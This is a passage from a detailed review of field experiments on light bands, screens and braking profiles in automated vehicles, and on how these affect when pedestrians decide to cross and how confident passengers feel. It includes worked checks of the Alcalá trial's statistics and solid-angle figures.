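An early signal may not help even when it is correct. Sun and colleagues compared a display that came on at a fixed distance with one that came on only when software judged that the car and the pedestrian had misread each other. In virtual reality, when the car yielded, their measure of crossing efficiency was 12.8% better with the selective display than with the fixed one. For one participant, the fixed display lit up before they had looked at the car, and they then paused and watched the car for 3.75 seconds in all. With the selective display, the same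 person set off one second after the prompt. This is only one case, but it suggests that a signal doesn't help if it arrives before the pedestrian is ready to use it.

### Feelings followed the braking as well as the light

Participants in Braunschweig rated each encounter on a tablet. Their sense of safety while crossing averaged 6.01 out of 7 with the pulsing band, 5.21 with no light and 4.99 with the steady band. Trust was rated 5.53 with the pulsing band and 4.74 with the steady band. The paper's abstract also reports more trust with the pulsing band than with no light, but that difference was not significant in the results.

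When the van showed the pulsing band, people trusted it more if it braked early (5.84) than if it braked late (5.23), and they felt safer while crossing (6.21 against 5.81). On the common clock they set off at the same moment in both cases, so they acted on the light either way. With no light, early and late braking produced much the same ratings. The interaction between light and braking was significant for trust (partial eta squared 0.08) and for how safe the van's behaviour seemed (0.12), but not for crossing times.

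The steady band fared worst. On a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant, the published averages imply a score of about 3.9 for the steady band with early braking, compared with about 6.3 with late braking. This is probably because participants knew a pulse meant yielding, so when the van slowed gently and the band stayed steady, they waited for a signal that never came. In Faas's experiment, the steady light had produced most of the improvement in how safe people felt, so a light that reassures people on its own can evidently unsettle them once they have learned to expect a further signal from it.

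### What participants knew before they crossed

In training, the Braunschweig participants first met the van twice without any light, and it yielded on only one of the runs. Next, the van stopped 37.5 m away and the experimenter showed them the steady and pulsing bands. All 43 confirmed that they could tell the two apart. They then did three more practice runs with the lights in use.

Over the whole session, including the training runs, the van yielded in all six encounters with the band lit, steady or pulsing, but in only three of the seven with the band off. A lit band therefore always meant that the van would stop. Participants don't seem to have used this cue, because they stepped out no sooner with the steady band than with no light. But the researchers had announced the two drive-past trials in advance, which gave participants a good reason to hesitate whenever the band was off.

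The participants' task also shaped the result. Lau and colleagues asked people to cross as soon as they recognised that the vehicle intended to yield, wording they chose so that nobody would walk out too early. This made the crossing close to a recognition test, although Fuest's participants had often recognised that a car would yield before they were willing to cross. Pedestrians on an ordinary street have no such instruction and may prefer to wait.

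Participants also wore ear muffs, because the electric van makes an audible sound when it slows by regenerative braking. The muffs kept this sound from influencing the comparison, but they also removed a cue that pedestrians could otherwise use, which would have helped most in the trials without a light. This probably made the light look more useful than it would be on a quiet street. On a noisy street, the difference might be small.

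The experiment gives good evidence that trained pedestrians who could not hear the van, and whose task was to react to its intention, reacted about a second sooner to a pulsing lamp than to braking alone. It doesn't show that people seeing the light for the first time would start crossing a second sooner, and the team recommends studying first encounters.

It is still reasonable to train participants, because drivers and pedestrians had to learn what turn indicators mean, and a standard eHMI would become familiar in the same way. Lau and colleagues wanted all participants to start with the same knowledge, and they cite a study in which people understood a light band after at most three encounters. *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* tracks this learning over three sessions. Researchers still commonly instruct participants. In the virtual-reality experiment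 *eHMI for All* (2026), the introductory text told pedestrians that one of the vehicles would stop for them and that the LED strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross.

Experiments of this kind estimate how people would behave once everyone knows the signal. Anyone deciding whether to put lights on cars next year needs to know how people would behave before then. The BMW simulator result suggests the lights could have little effect at first, since the pulsing band led to earlier crossings only after an explanation. In Munich, however, participants set off 0.89 seconds sooner even though nobody had explained the lights and they thought the study was about GPS. They saw each light three times, so some of them may have worked out its meaning.

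### Orbassano: a computer at the wheel

The previous two trials depended on a hidden person braking consistently. Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, instead used an automated Jeep Renegade that controlled its own speed, detected the pedestrian and switched on its light, with a safety driver in the driver's seat for emergencies. They know of no earlier real-world study that combined a machine-controlled car with an eHMI.

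The 24 participants worked for the Fiat research centre that supplied the car, though none was an expert in automated driving. The paper's abstract reports 20 participants. Because of missing video and GPS dropouts, each comparison of crossing decisions included between 17 and 20 people.

Participants in this study did not cross the road but raised an arm to respond. Each stood beside the test track, looking away from the car as it approached from the left at up to about 13 km/h. When the car was roughly 10, 15 or 20 m away, the experimenter told the participant to step into the zone where the car could detect people and turn towards the car. In the first nine trials, participants raised an arm when they felt safe to cross. In later trials, they raised it when they noticed the car slowing down or when they saw its light, depending on the task. The crossing trials came first so that questions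 about lights and braking would not influence them. The team timed each response from the moment the car began its final, steady deceleration to a stop, which it identified from the speed record.

The car showed either no light, a full band that pulsed slowly, or a partial band that followed the pedestrian. The researchers did not explain the lights, because they wanted to know how people would interpret them.

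Neither light changed when people felt safe to cross at any of the three distances (p values from 0.28 to 0.78), and neither helped them notice the braking sooner. People were confident in their decisions with or without a light, and average ratings ranged from 8.75 to 9.38 out of 10. At 10 m, confidence was 8.96 with no light, 8.83 with the full band and 8.75 with the partial one. Ratings this high left little room for a light to improve them. Munich's summary of the interACT tests describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the partial band may have increased confidence and comfort, but the ratings that Horn and colleagues published do not support this.

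A car travelling at 13 km/h takes 5.5 seconds to cover 20 m. A person can walk across a three-metre lane in about two seconds, so participants did not need to know whether the car would stop. At that distance, most raised their arm before the car had started to brake. Most were not waiting for information, so the light could not have helped them.

| | Munich | Braunschweig | Orbassano |
|---|---|---|---|
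| Who drove | Hidden person | Hidden person | Computer |
| Approach speed | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | About 13 km/h |
| Distance when the light signal began | 7 m | 27.5 m | About 10, 15 or 20 m |
| TTC at that distance | 1.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.8, 4.2 or 5.5 s |
| Researchers explained the light first | No | Yes | No |
| Response | Crossed | Crossed | Raised an arm |
| Earlier response with the pulsing band | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | None detected |

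The instructions alone cannot explain this pattern, because neither the Munich nor the Orbassano trial explained the lights, yet their results differed. Speed and distance explain it better. Horn and colleagues cite earlier simulator work in which flashing headlights affected crossing only at about 40 to 56 km/h and with gaps of two or three seconds. However, the Orbassano trial also measured a different response from the other two, and raising an arm carries no risk if the judgement is wrong. The small sample and uneven timing are further reasons for doubt. The experimenter judged by eye when the car reached each marker, and participants took a moment to react, so the car's actual distance varied by four or five metres within each distance condition, which is more than a second of driving at 13 km/h.

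The trial is more informative about how people interpreted the lights. The designers intended each light to mean that the car was giving way. Only nine of the 29 answers about the full band came close to that, with five people saying that the car was braking and four that it was safe to cross. Thirteen said that the car had detected them. For the partial band, 14 of 24 answers were about detection, and eight of those added that the car knew their position. One person said "It was like an eye". Four answers about the full band and five about the partial band gave no interpretation.

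These answers make sense because the light came on when the participant stepped into the detection zone, so "the car has seen me" correctly described what triggered it. That message is less useful, though, since a car can detect a pedestrian and still keep going. In Munich, too, people stepped out significantly earlier with the band that signalled yielding than with no light, but not with the band that signalled detection. Loew and colleagues suggest that people may need extra time to infer from "I saw you" that the car will stop.

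Participants noticed the partial band from further away than the full band in the 15 and 20 m conditions, which surprised the researchers because larger objects are usually easier to see. They think the small light stood out because it moved against the dark strip. The slow pulsing of the full band may also have contributed. Its lights dimmed to 2% of their peak brightness in every cycle, and at the slower of the two pulse rates a cycle lasted 2.5 seconds, in which the car covered about 9 m. Someone who looked up during the dark part of the cycle would have seen the band late. Pulsing slow enough to look calm may therefore be a poor choice for a signal that people have only two or three seconds to notice.

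### Text and symbols in the field

Pedestrians may understand text or a familiar symbol without the explanation that a light band needs. Comparing them is therefore important, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on screens. For example, in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) showed 23 people three styles of braking with and without a text display. Harsher braking made people less willing to cross, and the text could reduce this effect.

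Sun and colleagues' table of recent studies includes a 2025 field experiment in which Tang and colleagues compared text, symbols and lights. Unlike the car in Munich, the vehicle yielded in some encounters and not in others. The paper's title refers to decisions, comprehensibility and perceived safety, which are all needed to tell whether a display that people understand better also leads them to act sooner.

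*The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Alhawiti and colleagues, 2024) tested a more explicit display than any light band. Sun and colleagues list it as another field experiment in which the vehicle did not always yield. The most informative version combined a green light, a sign identifying the vehicle as robotic and a countdown timer. It significantly raised willingness to cross, and in a follow-up experiment every participant was willing to cross with this display. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the displays followed almost the same pattern. But a green light with a countdown works much like a pedestrian signal at a junction, so Clamann's objection to "safe to cross" applies here too, because the car cannot control traffic in the next lane.

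## Alcalá: an automated car at a real crosswalk

In a trial at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, 32 people walked over a marked crosswalk in front of an AV that did its own braking. The car in Orbassano also drove itself, but nobody crossed in front of it, while in Munich and Braunschweig people did cross but a hidden person drove. Izquierdo and colleagues released the Alcalá results as a preprint in 2023. The journal version followed in 2024, with stricter statistics and one changed conclusion.

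The Alcalá researchers had found no earlier field trial, apart from their own preliminary study, that combined an automated driving system with pedestrians who were free to behave as they liked. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test that comes close, on another campus near Madrid. An AV drove repeatedly along a 30 m route among students and local residents on foot, with a display that showed closed eyes when the car had not detected them. The researchers there filmed 135 pedestrians in 36 videos. The Alcalá trial had far fewer people, but the car approached each of them in the same way, and each person experienced every combination of braking and light.

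### How the trial ran

The crosswalk was on a single-lane campus road, and the pedestrian had priority. The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake 40 m from the crosswalk for the gentle stop or 20 m for the hard one, which the team called "aggressive". The computer used precise satellite positioning to detect when the car reached the braking point, so the pedestrian's actions did not affect the braking.

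A light band in the front bumper was either on or off. When on, it changed from red to green as the car slowed and went out once the car had stopped. When off, it was practically invisible against the black plastic. The team showed participants all three states beforehand and explained that red meant the car was travelling at its cruising speed and green meant it had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly. They did not say that the car would stop.

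Each pedestrian waited with their back to the road until a staff member told them to turn round and walk to the crosswalk. Martín Serrano and colleagues, who report on 18 people at the same crosswalk with the same car, add that staff gave the cue when the car was about 40 m away, and that parked cars and plants blocked the view to the left for the first two or three steps. Participants crossed only to a central island, to keep them away from traffic in the other direction.

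There were five runs. In the first, the car drove past without stopping and without any light, to convince participants that it might not yield. The other four came in random order:

- gentle braking, light off
- hard braking, light off
- gentle braking, light on
- hard braking, light on

People took part in pairs. One sat in the car as a passenger, with the internal screen on or off, while the other crossed. They then swapped roles and repeated the runs in the same order.

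### From a video frame to a distance

Once the researchers had found the video frame of the crossing event, they read the car's distance and speed at that moment from its log. Martín Serrano and colleagues report that the camera recorded ten frames a second. A car at 15 km/h moves about 40 cm between frames, so choosing a neighbouring frame would hardly change the result.

The figures for the worked example are less consistent. The preprint puts the crossing event, when the pedestrian entered the lane with the car 8 m away at 14 km/h, 2.3 seconds after the start of braking. Losing 16 km/h in that time takes about 1.9 m/s², so this must have been a hard-braking run. In the journal version, Izquierdo and colleagues give 17 km/h and 1.2 seconds for what looks like the same crossing. That would take 3.0 m/s², much harder braking than in either programmed stop. A delay between the brake command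 and the braking itself could explain part of the mismatch, as could an error in aligning the video with the log.

The crossing event is an objective measure of exposure to the car, but exposure can come before a firm decision to cross as well as after it. The text identifies the event with a picture whose caption describes a pedestrian who is not comfortable crossing while the car is moving. The next caption places the decision to cross at the point where the car has almost stopped. A person can evidently put a foot in the lane while still hesitating.

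### What the solid angle adds

A pedestrian at the kerb sees the approaching car as a shape that grows, so Izquierdo and colleagues calculated its solid angle, which measures how much of a person's view an object fills. The unit is the steradian (sr), and the whole view in every direction comes to about 12.6 sr. They treat the car as a box:

Ω = H (W cos α + L sin α) / r²

Here H, W and L are the car's height, width and length, r is the straight-line distance to the pedestrian, and α is the angle between the car's direction of travel and that line. The formula includes a sine term because a pedestrian at the roadside sees some of the car's side as well as its front.

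A bus and a small car at the same distance and speed have the same TTC, but the bus fills more of the pedestrian's view. The solid angle could therefore help compare how pedestrians react to vehicles of different sizes. Its growth rate may matter too, because rapid growth is a visual warning that something is about to hit you. For a car seen from the front, this rate is 2HWv/d³, so at a constant speed, halving the distance makes it eight times larger.

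At Alcalá there was only one car, in one lane, so the solid angle gave the same information as the distance. In the significance tests, the solid angle was significantly smaller wherever the distance was significantly larger. The solid angle's growth rate also would not have given pedestrians an early sign that the car was yielding. In the worked example, the growth rate kept rising until about a second after the person had entered the lane, although the car was braking throughout.

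The published values also look wrong. For the car at 8 m, the preprint gives a solid angle of 0.5 sr, growing by 0.4 sr per second. With a car 1.5 m high, 1.8 m wide and 4.3 m long, and a pedestrian 3 m from the middle of the lane, their formula gives about 0.07 sr, growing by about 0.07 sr per second at 14 km/h. The solid angle reaches 0.5 sr only when the car is about 2 m away. The team reports that the pedestrian entered the lane 0.8 seconds after the growth rate passed 0.2 sr per second, which they treat as the threshold for a reaction, but the rate from their formula is only about a third of that. They also state the threshold once in radians per second and once in steradians per second, which are units for different quantities.

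### What people did and what they said

People entered the lane at a greater distance from the car when it braked gently, whether the light was on or off. The light increased that distance further when the car braked gently, but made no significant difference to distance or speed when it braked hard. Izquierdo and colleagues published the distances, speeds and times to collision as box plots and significance tests, without averages, so it is unclear how many metres the light added.

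The questionnaires gave a different picture. After each run, participants rated their confidence that the car would stop for them, from 1 (none) to 7 (total). They also rated the braking from 1 (too conservative) through 4 (adequate) to 7 (too aggressive). The published counts of answers give these averages:

| Braking | Light | Confidence that the car would yield | People answering 6 or 7 (of 32) | Rating of the braking |
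|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.3 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Gentle | On | 6.2 | 26 | 2.9 |
| Hard | Off | 4.7 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Hard | On | 5.3 | 17 | 4.3 |

The light raised confidence significantly with both kinds of braking, by 0.9 points with the gentle stop and 0.6 with the hard one. With hard braking, however, people did not enter the lane at a significantly greater distance when the light was used. Faas's participants had shown a similar difference between how they felt and when they crossed at an intersection.

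The trial compared a mild stop with an ordinary one, although Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that an eHMI does not change behaviour much in "high-risk scenarios" and write of "real danger" in the preprint. With the light off, 21 of the 32 participants called the hard stop adequate, the other 11 called it somewhat aggressive, and nobody chose a stronger word. The hard stop was only a third as hard as the aggressive stop in Dey's experiment, and Izquierdo and colleagues note that it left a large margin for reaction.

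Before and after the whole session, participants also rated how confident they would be dealing with an AV on foot. Of the 32 participants, 24 gave a higher rating afterwards, seven gave the same rating and one gave a lower one. (A table caption gives 25, but the entries add up to 24.) The average rose from 4.2 to 5.2 out of 7. Participants had also ridden in the car by then, so the rise cannot be attributed to the light. Volunteers may also feel some pressure to sound reassured when their colleagues or relatives are running the study.

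### How firm the statistics are

For every pair of runs, the researchers tested whether the first value was larger than the second, and then whether the second was larger than the first, each time with a 5% threshold. A one-sided test suits a prediction made in advance. Running it in both directions amounts to a two-sided test with a 10% threshold, which produces twice as many false positives as the usual 5%.

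The preprint mentions no correction for the number of tests, and four runs produce 12 such tests for every measure. In the journal version, the team applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, but did not report that number. The main distance results remained significant, but one questionnaire result changed. In the preprint, gentle braking made people more confident even with the light off, but in the journal version it did so only with the light on.

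The claim that the light works only with gentle braking is based on one significant result and one that was not significant. These results don't establish a difference, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. A direct test would have compared the gain from the light in the gentle and hard runs, as Lau and colleagues did in Braunschweig, but Izquierdo and colleagues report no such test. With 32 people, the trial was only slightly more sensitive than the one in Delft, which had 24, and the correction lowered its sensitivity. It could have missed a modest effect of the light in the hard-braking runs.

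### Three measures, one finding

Distance, speed and TTC all pointed the same way in most comparisons, which may look like three pieces of evidence. However, a car that brakes uniformly has only one possible speed at each distance d from its stopping point. For a deceleration of a, the braking formula gives that speed as

v = √(2ad)

and therefore

TTC = d / v = √(d / 2a).

The distance and the braking profile determine the other two numbers. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023), who describe a virtual version of the same trial in *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, acknowledge that distance and speed give the same information here because the deceleration is constant.

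A car 10 m from its stopping point is travelling at 15 km/h in the gentle braking profile (0.87 m/s²) and 21 km/h in the hard one (1.74 m/s²), which gives TTCs of 2.4 and 1.7 seconds. If a pedestrian enters the lane at that point, the TTC is 0.7 seconds longer with gentle braking, even if the pedestrian behaves identically. A longer TTC in the gentle runs therefore partly reflects the braking.

People entered the lane at a higher car speed when the car braked gently than when it braked hard. While braking, the gentle car reaches any given speed twice as far from its stopping point as the hard-braking car does, for example 15 km/h at 10 m instead of 5 m. A typical participant must therefore have entered the lane at more than double the distance in the gentle runs.

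In practice the car stops short of the pedestrian, and this changes how TTC behaves. If the person's path is c metres beyond the stopping point,

TTC = (d + c) / √(2ad),

which falls as the car approaches, reaches its lowest value when d equals c, and then rises again, because the car's speed drops to zero while it is still some distance away. Suppose c is 3 m and the car brakes hard. The TTC is 2.2 seconds at 10 m from the stopping point, 1.9 seconds at 3 m and 2.7 seconds at half a metre. Izquierdo and colleagues did find that TTC sometimes began to rise before people entered the lane. A high TTC can therefore mean that someone stepped out early and boldly, or that they waited until the car had practically stopped.

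In the hard-braking runs, time to collision (TTC) was significantly higher with the light off than with it on, in both the preprint and the journal version. The team's summary omits this and states that the light had no effect on crossing when the car braked hard. One explanation is that without the light some people waited until the car had nearly stopped, while with it they crossed when the car was still rolling. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a similar result in the virtual version. If so, the light did change behaviour in these runs, but the distance and speed measures were not sensitive enough to show it. However, TTC is very large when a car is moving at walking pace, so two or three very patient participants could have shifted the average on their own.

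### Did the car's movement outweigh the light?

Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive from the car's movement affects their decision to cross more than the information from the eHMI does. Their best evidence is that people entered the lane when the car was farther away if it braked gently with no light than if it braked hard with the light on. Dey similarly found that people followed the car's movement when it conflicted with the light.

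However, distance is a poor measure for this comparison. Both cars passed the 40 m point at 30 km/h, at about the moment the pedestrian turned round. One then began to slow, while the other kept its speed for another 2.4 seconds. The distances and speeds below are derived from the two programmed profiles.

| Time after the car passed the 40 m point | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 18.9 m away, 21 km/h | 15.3 m away, 26 km/h |
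| 4 s | 13.6 m away, 18 km/h | 8.9 m away, 20 km/h |
| 5 s | 9.2 m away, 14 km/h | 4.2 m away, 14 km/h |
| 6 s | 5.6 m away, 11 km/h | 1.3 m away, 8 km/h |

Someone who ignored the car and always entered the lane five seconds after it passed the 40 m point would appear to accept a distance of 9.2 m in one case and 4.2 m in the other. It would be wrong to conclude that gentle braking made this person decide earlier, because the decision came at the same time in both cases. The higher speeds in the gentle runs could mean either that people entered sooner when the car braked gently, or that they generally entered more than 4.8 seconds after the 40 m point, when the gently braking car is the faster one.

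Martín Serrano and colleagues measured crossing initiation time for 18 people on the real road, from when the pedestrian first saw the car until they decided to cross. With the light off, this time did not differ significantly between gentle and hard braking, but the car's distance at the decision did, as we would expect if the distance mostly reflected where the car happened to be. With the light on, people decided sooner when the car braked gently.

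They also decided sooner with hard braking and the light than with gentle braking and no light, which reverses the ranking by distance. The light may therefore have mattered at least as much as the braking for decision time. The sample is small, and these 18 people may well be among the 32, since both papers report on the same field campaign. Still, the times are a good reason not to conclude from the distances that braking mattered more than the light.

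### A green light that came late

The timing of the signal could also explain the missing effect in the hard-braking runs. The light band changed colour when the car slowed, so when the car braked later, pedestrians also saw the signal later, with the car much nearer. The two papers disagree about when the colour changed. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, the band turned green when the car began to brake. According to Martín Serrano and colleagues, it turned green only after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, which is 12 m in the gentle stop and 6 m in the hard one. They repeat this in the journal version of their paper and describe it as the setting for both the road trial and its virtual copy.

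Participants in Braunschweig took about two seconds to set off after the band began to pulse. If the Alcalá participants needed as long, they would have set off with the car in these positions, measured to its stopping point:

| When the band turned green | Gentle: at green | Gentle: two seconds later | Hard: at green | Hard: two seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of braking | 40 m, 30 km/h | 25 m, 24 km/h | 20 m, 30 km/h | 7 m, 18 km/h |
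| After 30% of the braking distance | 28 m, 25 km/h | 16 m, 19 km/h | 14 m, 25 km/h | 3.5 m, 13 km/h |

In the gentle runs, under both accounts, the green light comes on with plenty of time to prompt people to cross earlier. In the hard runs, it comes on late under both accounts. By the time a pedestrian has seen the light, understood it and acted, the car has visibly slowed and is only a few metres from stopping, so someone watching only the car would be ready to cross at about the same time. If the 30% account is right, the light could hardly have helped in the hard runs.

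The red phase may also have reduced the light's benefit. A pedestrian who turned round when the car was 40 m away faced up to 2.4 seconds of red before a hard stop by Izquierdo's account, and up to 3.2 seconds by Martín Serrano's. Before a gentle stop, the corresponding times are zero and 1.6 seconds, and much of that may have passed while parked cars still blocked the view. Participants knew that red meant the car was cruising, and most people have learned since childhood not to walk on red. In the hard runs, the light may have held people back with red and then encouraged them to cross with green, with little net gain. In the gentle runs they would have seen mainly green, so having the light on was not the same treatment in both cases.

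The Braunschweig study is the closest comparison, because its light began to pulse at the same distance in both braking patterns. With the light, people stepped out about a second earlier even when the van stopped late, and that stop was harder than the hard stop at Alcalá. So braking this hard does not cancel the benefit of a light that comes on in time. The comparison is imperfect, because the Braunschweig participants had trained with the light and could not hear the van. But it makes the late timing of the light at Alcalá at least as good an explanation as the idea that pedestrians give more weight to the car's movement than to its signal. Running the hard stop with a green light at 40 m and no red phase would help to separate the two explanations.

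Izquierdo and colleagues also take their results as support for red and green over the turquoise that Rouchitsas and Alm recommend. Their car showed only red and green, so the trial didn't compare them with turquoise. The team chose green because people associate it with "go", so it also carried more meaning than their explanation gave it.

### Who took part, and what they had learned

The team recruited university staff, friends, relatives and others. Two of the 34 participants could not finish because of technical problems. The remaining 18 men and 14 women had a mean age of 39.7 years (SD 12.6) and were a much broader group than the students in Munich. Still, many were connected to the university that built the car, and people who know its makers may trust it more than strangers would. All runs took place in sunny daylight, and nobody was under 18.

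The researchers did not tell participants that the car would stop, but participants knew that the backup driver behind the sun visor would step in to prevent serious harm. They also knew which run was the drive-past. The car always stopped in the other four runs, so participants may have learned to expect this, as in Munich. The random order spread this learning across the conditions, but the learning could still have reduced the differences between them.

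The second person in each pair had already sat in the car while it stopped four times for their partner. Izquierdo and colleagues found no difference in crossing behaviour between people who had ridden first and people who had walked first, but with 16 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. In the questionnaires, people who had ridden first were significantly more confident that the car would yield when it braked hard with the light off, and they gave the light more credit in the hard-braking runs. These were two significant results out of 24, and chance alone would produce about one, but both are in the direction expected if riding in the car had taught people that it stops.

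## The screen inside the car: effects on passengers, and whether they reach the pedestrian

While one participant in the Alcalá trial walked to the crosswalk, their partner sat in the front passenger seat, facing the iHMI. The screen raised passengers' confidence when the car braked hard. But pedestrians could not see it, so it could affect their crossing only through someone inside the car.

### What passengers saw, heard and felt

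The screen stayed black in two of the four stopping runs. In the other two, a voice accompanied its messages, announcing the automated mode as the car set off, "pedestrian detected" when the car began to brake, and the end of automated mode once the car had stopped. A red border flashed around the live video of the pedestrian.

After each run, passengers rated their confidence in the car from 1 to 7. They also rated the braking on the same scale as the pedestrians, where 4 meant adequate and higher numbers meant more aggressive braking. The averages below come from the published counts of answers.

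| Braking | Screen | Confidence in the car | People answering 6 or 7 (of 32) | Rating of the braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.9 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Gentle | On | 6.2 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Hard | Off | 5.0 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Hard | On | 5.5 | 16 | 4.8 |

The screen raised confidence by about 0.5 points when the car braked hard and by about 0.2 points when it braked gently, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Izquierdo and colleagues infer that passengers can already tell from smooth braking that the car will stop. Ratings for the gentle stop may also have had little room to rise, because with the screen off 11 passengers had given it the top rating and ten more had given it a 6. As with the light band, the team did not directly test whether the screen helped more with one kind of braking than the other.

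Passengers' confidence depended more on braking than on the screen. They were significantly more confident after a gentle stop with the screen off than after a hard stop with it on. The same participants also judged the hard stop more severely as passengers, who feel the deceleration, than as pedestrians. With both interfaces off, 24 of the 32 called it more aggressive than adequate from inside the car, compared with 11 on foot, although the deceleration was the same.

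With the screen on, passengers also rated the gentle stop significantly closer to adequate, and the number who called it exactly adequate rose from 20 to 25. Most of the others found it too cautious. The team does not discuss this difference. Braking that starts 40 m before a crosswalk may seem too cautious to a passenger who has not noticed the pedestrian, and the message on the screen gave passengers the reason for it.

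The message might have helped more in the hard-braking runs if it had come earlier. The computer triggered the message and the braking at the same distance, so a passenger in a hard-braking run travelled towards the pedestrian at 30 km/h for an extra 2.4 seconds with no sign that the car had detected anyone. Testing a message at 40 m, followed by braking at 20 m, would show whether passengers are reassured by knowing that the car has detected someone or only by feeling it brake.

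When the team asked passengers directly whether the interface had improved their confidence, 21 answered "quite a lot" or more after the gentle stop and 18 after the hard one, although their confidence ratings had risen more with the hard stop.

More passengers chose sound and picture together as the most helpful signal than either one alone, though fewer than half did so. Of the 31 who noticed the interface in each run, 15 chose the combination after the gentle stop and 12 after the hard one. They had only experienced the two together, so they were judging parts of one display rather than comparing three versions.

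Before and after the session, participants also rated their confidence in using an AV. The average rose from 4.6 to 5.2, with 18 of the 32 giving a higher rating afterwards, 13 the same rating and one a lower rating. This increase, like the one in their confidence as pedestrians, cannot be attributed to any one interface.

### Why the trial cannot show an effect on crossing

The car followed the same programmed braking whether the screen was on or off, and the passenger could not change what it did. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore treated the two interfaces as independent and switched them on in the same runs, which halved the number of runs they needed. However, any effect of the screen on pedestrians would have appeared in the results as an effect of the light.

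The passenger's behaviour could conceivably influence the pedestrian. In the team's example from the camera inside the car, the passenger looks at the screen when the voice speaks, then at the pedestrian, and watches the pedestrian cross. The backup driver was hidden behind the sun visor, so a pedestrian looking for a face in the car might have seen the passenger's instead. The team did not analyse whether pedestrians noticed the passenger.

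The only indirect test compares people who rode first with people who walked first. Hearing "pedestrian detected" inside the car just as it braked might have led riders to step out sooner when they later crossed, but the two groups crossed similarly. The comparison is small, and it tests the effect of riding in general, because everyone who rode first had two runs with the screen on and two with it off. To isolate the screen's effect, one group would have to ride with it and another without it before both groups crossed.

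### Designing the inside and the outside together

Verstegen, Gao and colleagues, in *Combining Internal and External Communication*, point out that researchers study internal and external interfaces separately. They warn that the resulting designs may work differently and confuse people who switch between traffic roles. When the Alcalá car began to brake, for example, the passenger's screen flashed red to signal that the car had detected a pedestrian, while the light band outside turned green to signal much the same thing. Participants who swapped places had to learn opposite colours for the same event.

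European projects have tried to combine internal and external interfaces. InterACT, the project behind the cyan light bands, designed both around a single planning unit in the car (Schieben et al., 2020). HEIDI, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025, also took the driver into account. Its partners included BMW, Honda's research institute in Germany and the University of Alcalá. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes the aim as a "cooperative" interface. The system would use data about the driver and the pedestrian to choose the best joint action, such as who should go first, and communicate it to both.

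HEIDI's iHMI warns a driver about crossing pedestrians, whereas the Alcalá screen informed a passenger who had no task to perform. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to February 2024, exploratory simulator studies found that the iHMI improved perceived safety, acceptance and usability. These are all opinions about the system, and the report gives no figures for how early drivers braked or when pedestrians crossed.

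The project also planned experiments in which a driver in one simulator meets a pedestrian in another. This could measure the whole sequence from the warning through the driver's braking to the pedestrian's step, without putting anyone at risk. CORDIS's *Holistic and adaptivE Interface Design for human-technology Interactions* lists a 2025 project paper on such linked simulators. It also lists Mateo Jukic's 2025 driving-simulator study of whether explaining a takeover increases drivers' trust and acceptance, which again are attitudes rather than crossings.

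The project's partners did run a test with a real car, but the results they presented in February 2026 concern the outside display. Leute, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *EU-Project HEIDI*, describe a panel of 16 by 24 coloured pixels in the front of the car, with one symbol for "will stop" and another for "drive on". They tracked the car and 27 participants with 38 infrared cameras over more than 1,050 encounters. When the car stopped, the distance between car and pedestrian was 2.9 m (49%) greater with the display than without it, which implies an increase from about 5.9 m to 8.8 m.

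The difference was highly significant, but the slides do not say at what moment the team measured it, or who or what drove the car. Each participant also had about 39 encounters on average, enough to learn the symbols thoroughly. To estimate how earlier crossings might affect traffic, the team then simulated five cars following one another at 25 km/h, 18 m apart. In the simulation, the cars almost stopped without the display, but never slowed below 6.5 km/h with it.

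Leute and colleagues also propose allowing these displays only on cars at automation level 3 or higher. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and a person must take over on request. The car would also have to detect pedestrians reliably at 30 m, and the display would operate only below 55 km/h. The standard colour would be white, with cyan optional, whereas SAE recommends a cyan marker lamp.

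### A driver who brakes earlier

When a driver supervises the system or takes over on request, a warning could lead to earlier braking, which the pedestrian would see. This depends on how quickly the driver can act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual studies reporting averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with another task. Times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

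At 30 km/h, a car covers nearly 23 m in 2.72 seconds. If the system warned an average driver 40 m before the stopping point, about 17 m would remain when the driver took over, and stopping in that distance requires braking at 2.0 m/s², slightly harder than the hard stop at Alcalá. If the warning came at 20 m, the car would pass the stopping point before the driver had taken over. At 55 km/h, the top speed in the HEIDI proposal, the car would cover more than 41 m in the same time, well beyond the proposed detection range of 30 m. A car that detects a pedestrian this late has to brake by itself, and an iHMI can then only explain the braking to the person inside.

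Research on warnings for ordinary drivers also favours an early signal. In *Investigating the effect of urgency and modality of pedestrian alert warnings*, a simulator study, drivers warned earlier responded farther from the hazard. Drivers accepted the many false alarms that came with early warnings and disliked the latest warnings most. They were more confident with sound and a picture than with sound alone, but they did not drive better. The Alcalá passengers' preference for sound and picture together is therefore weak evidence that the combination would improve anything a pedestrian could see.

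False alarms could still cause trouble over time if drivers stop responding to the alarms. Alyamani, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms* that researchers have a limited understanding of how drivers respond to different kinds of alert when some are false.

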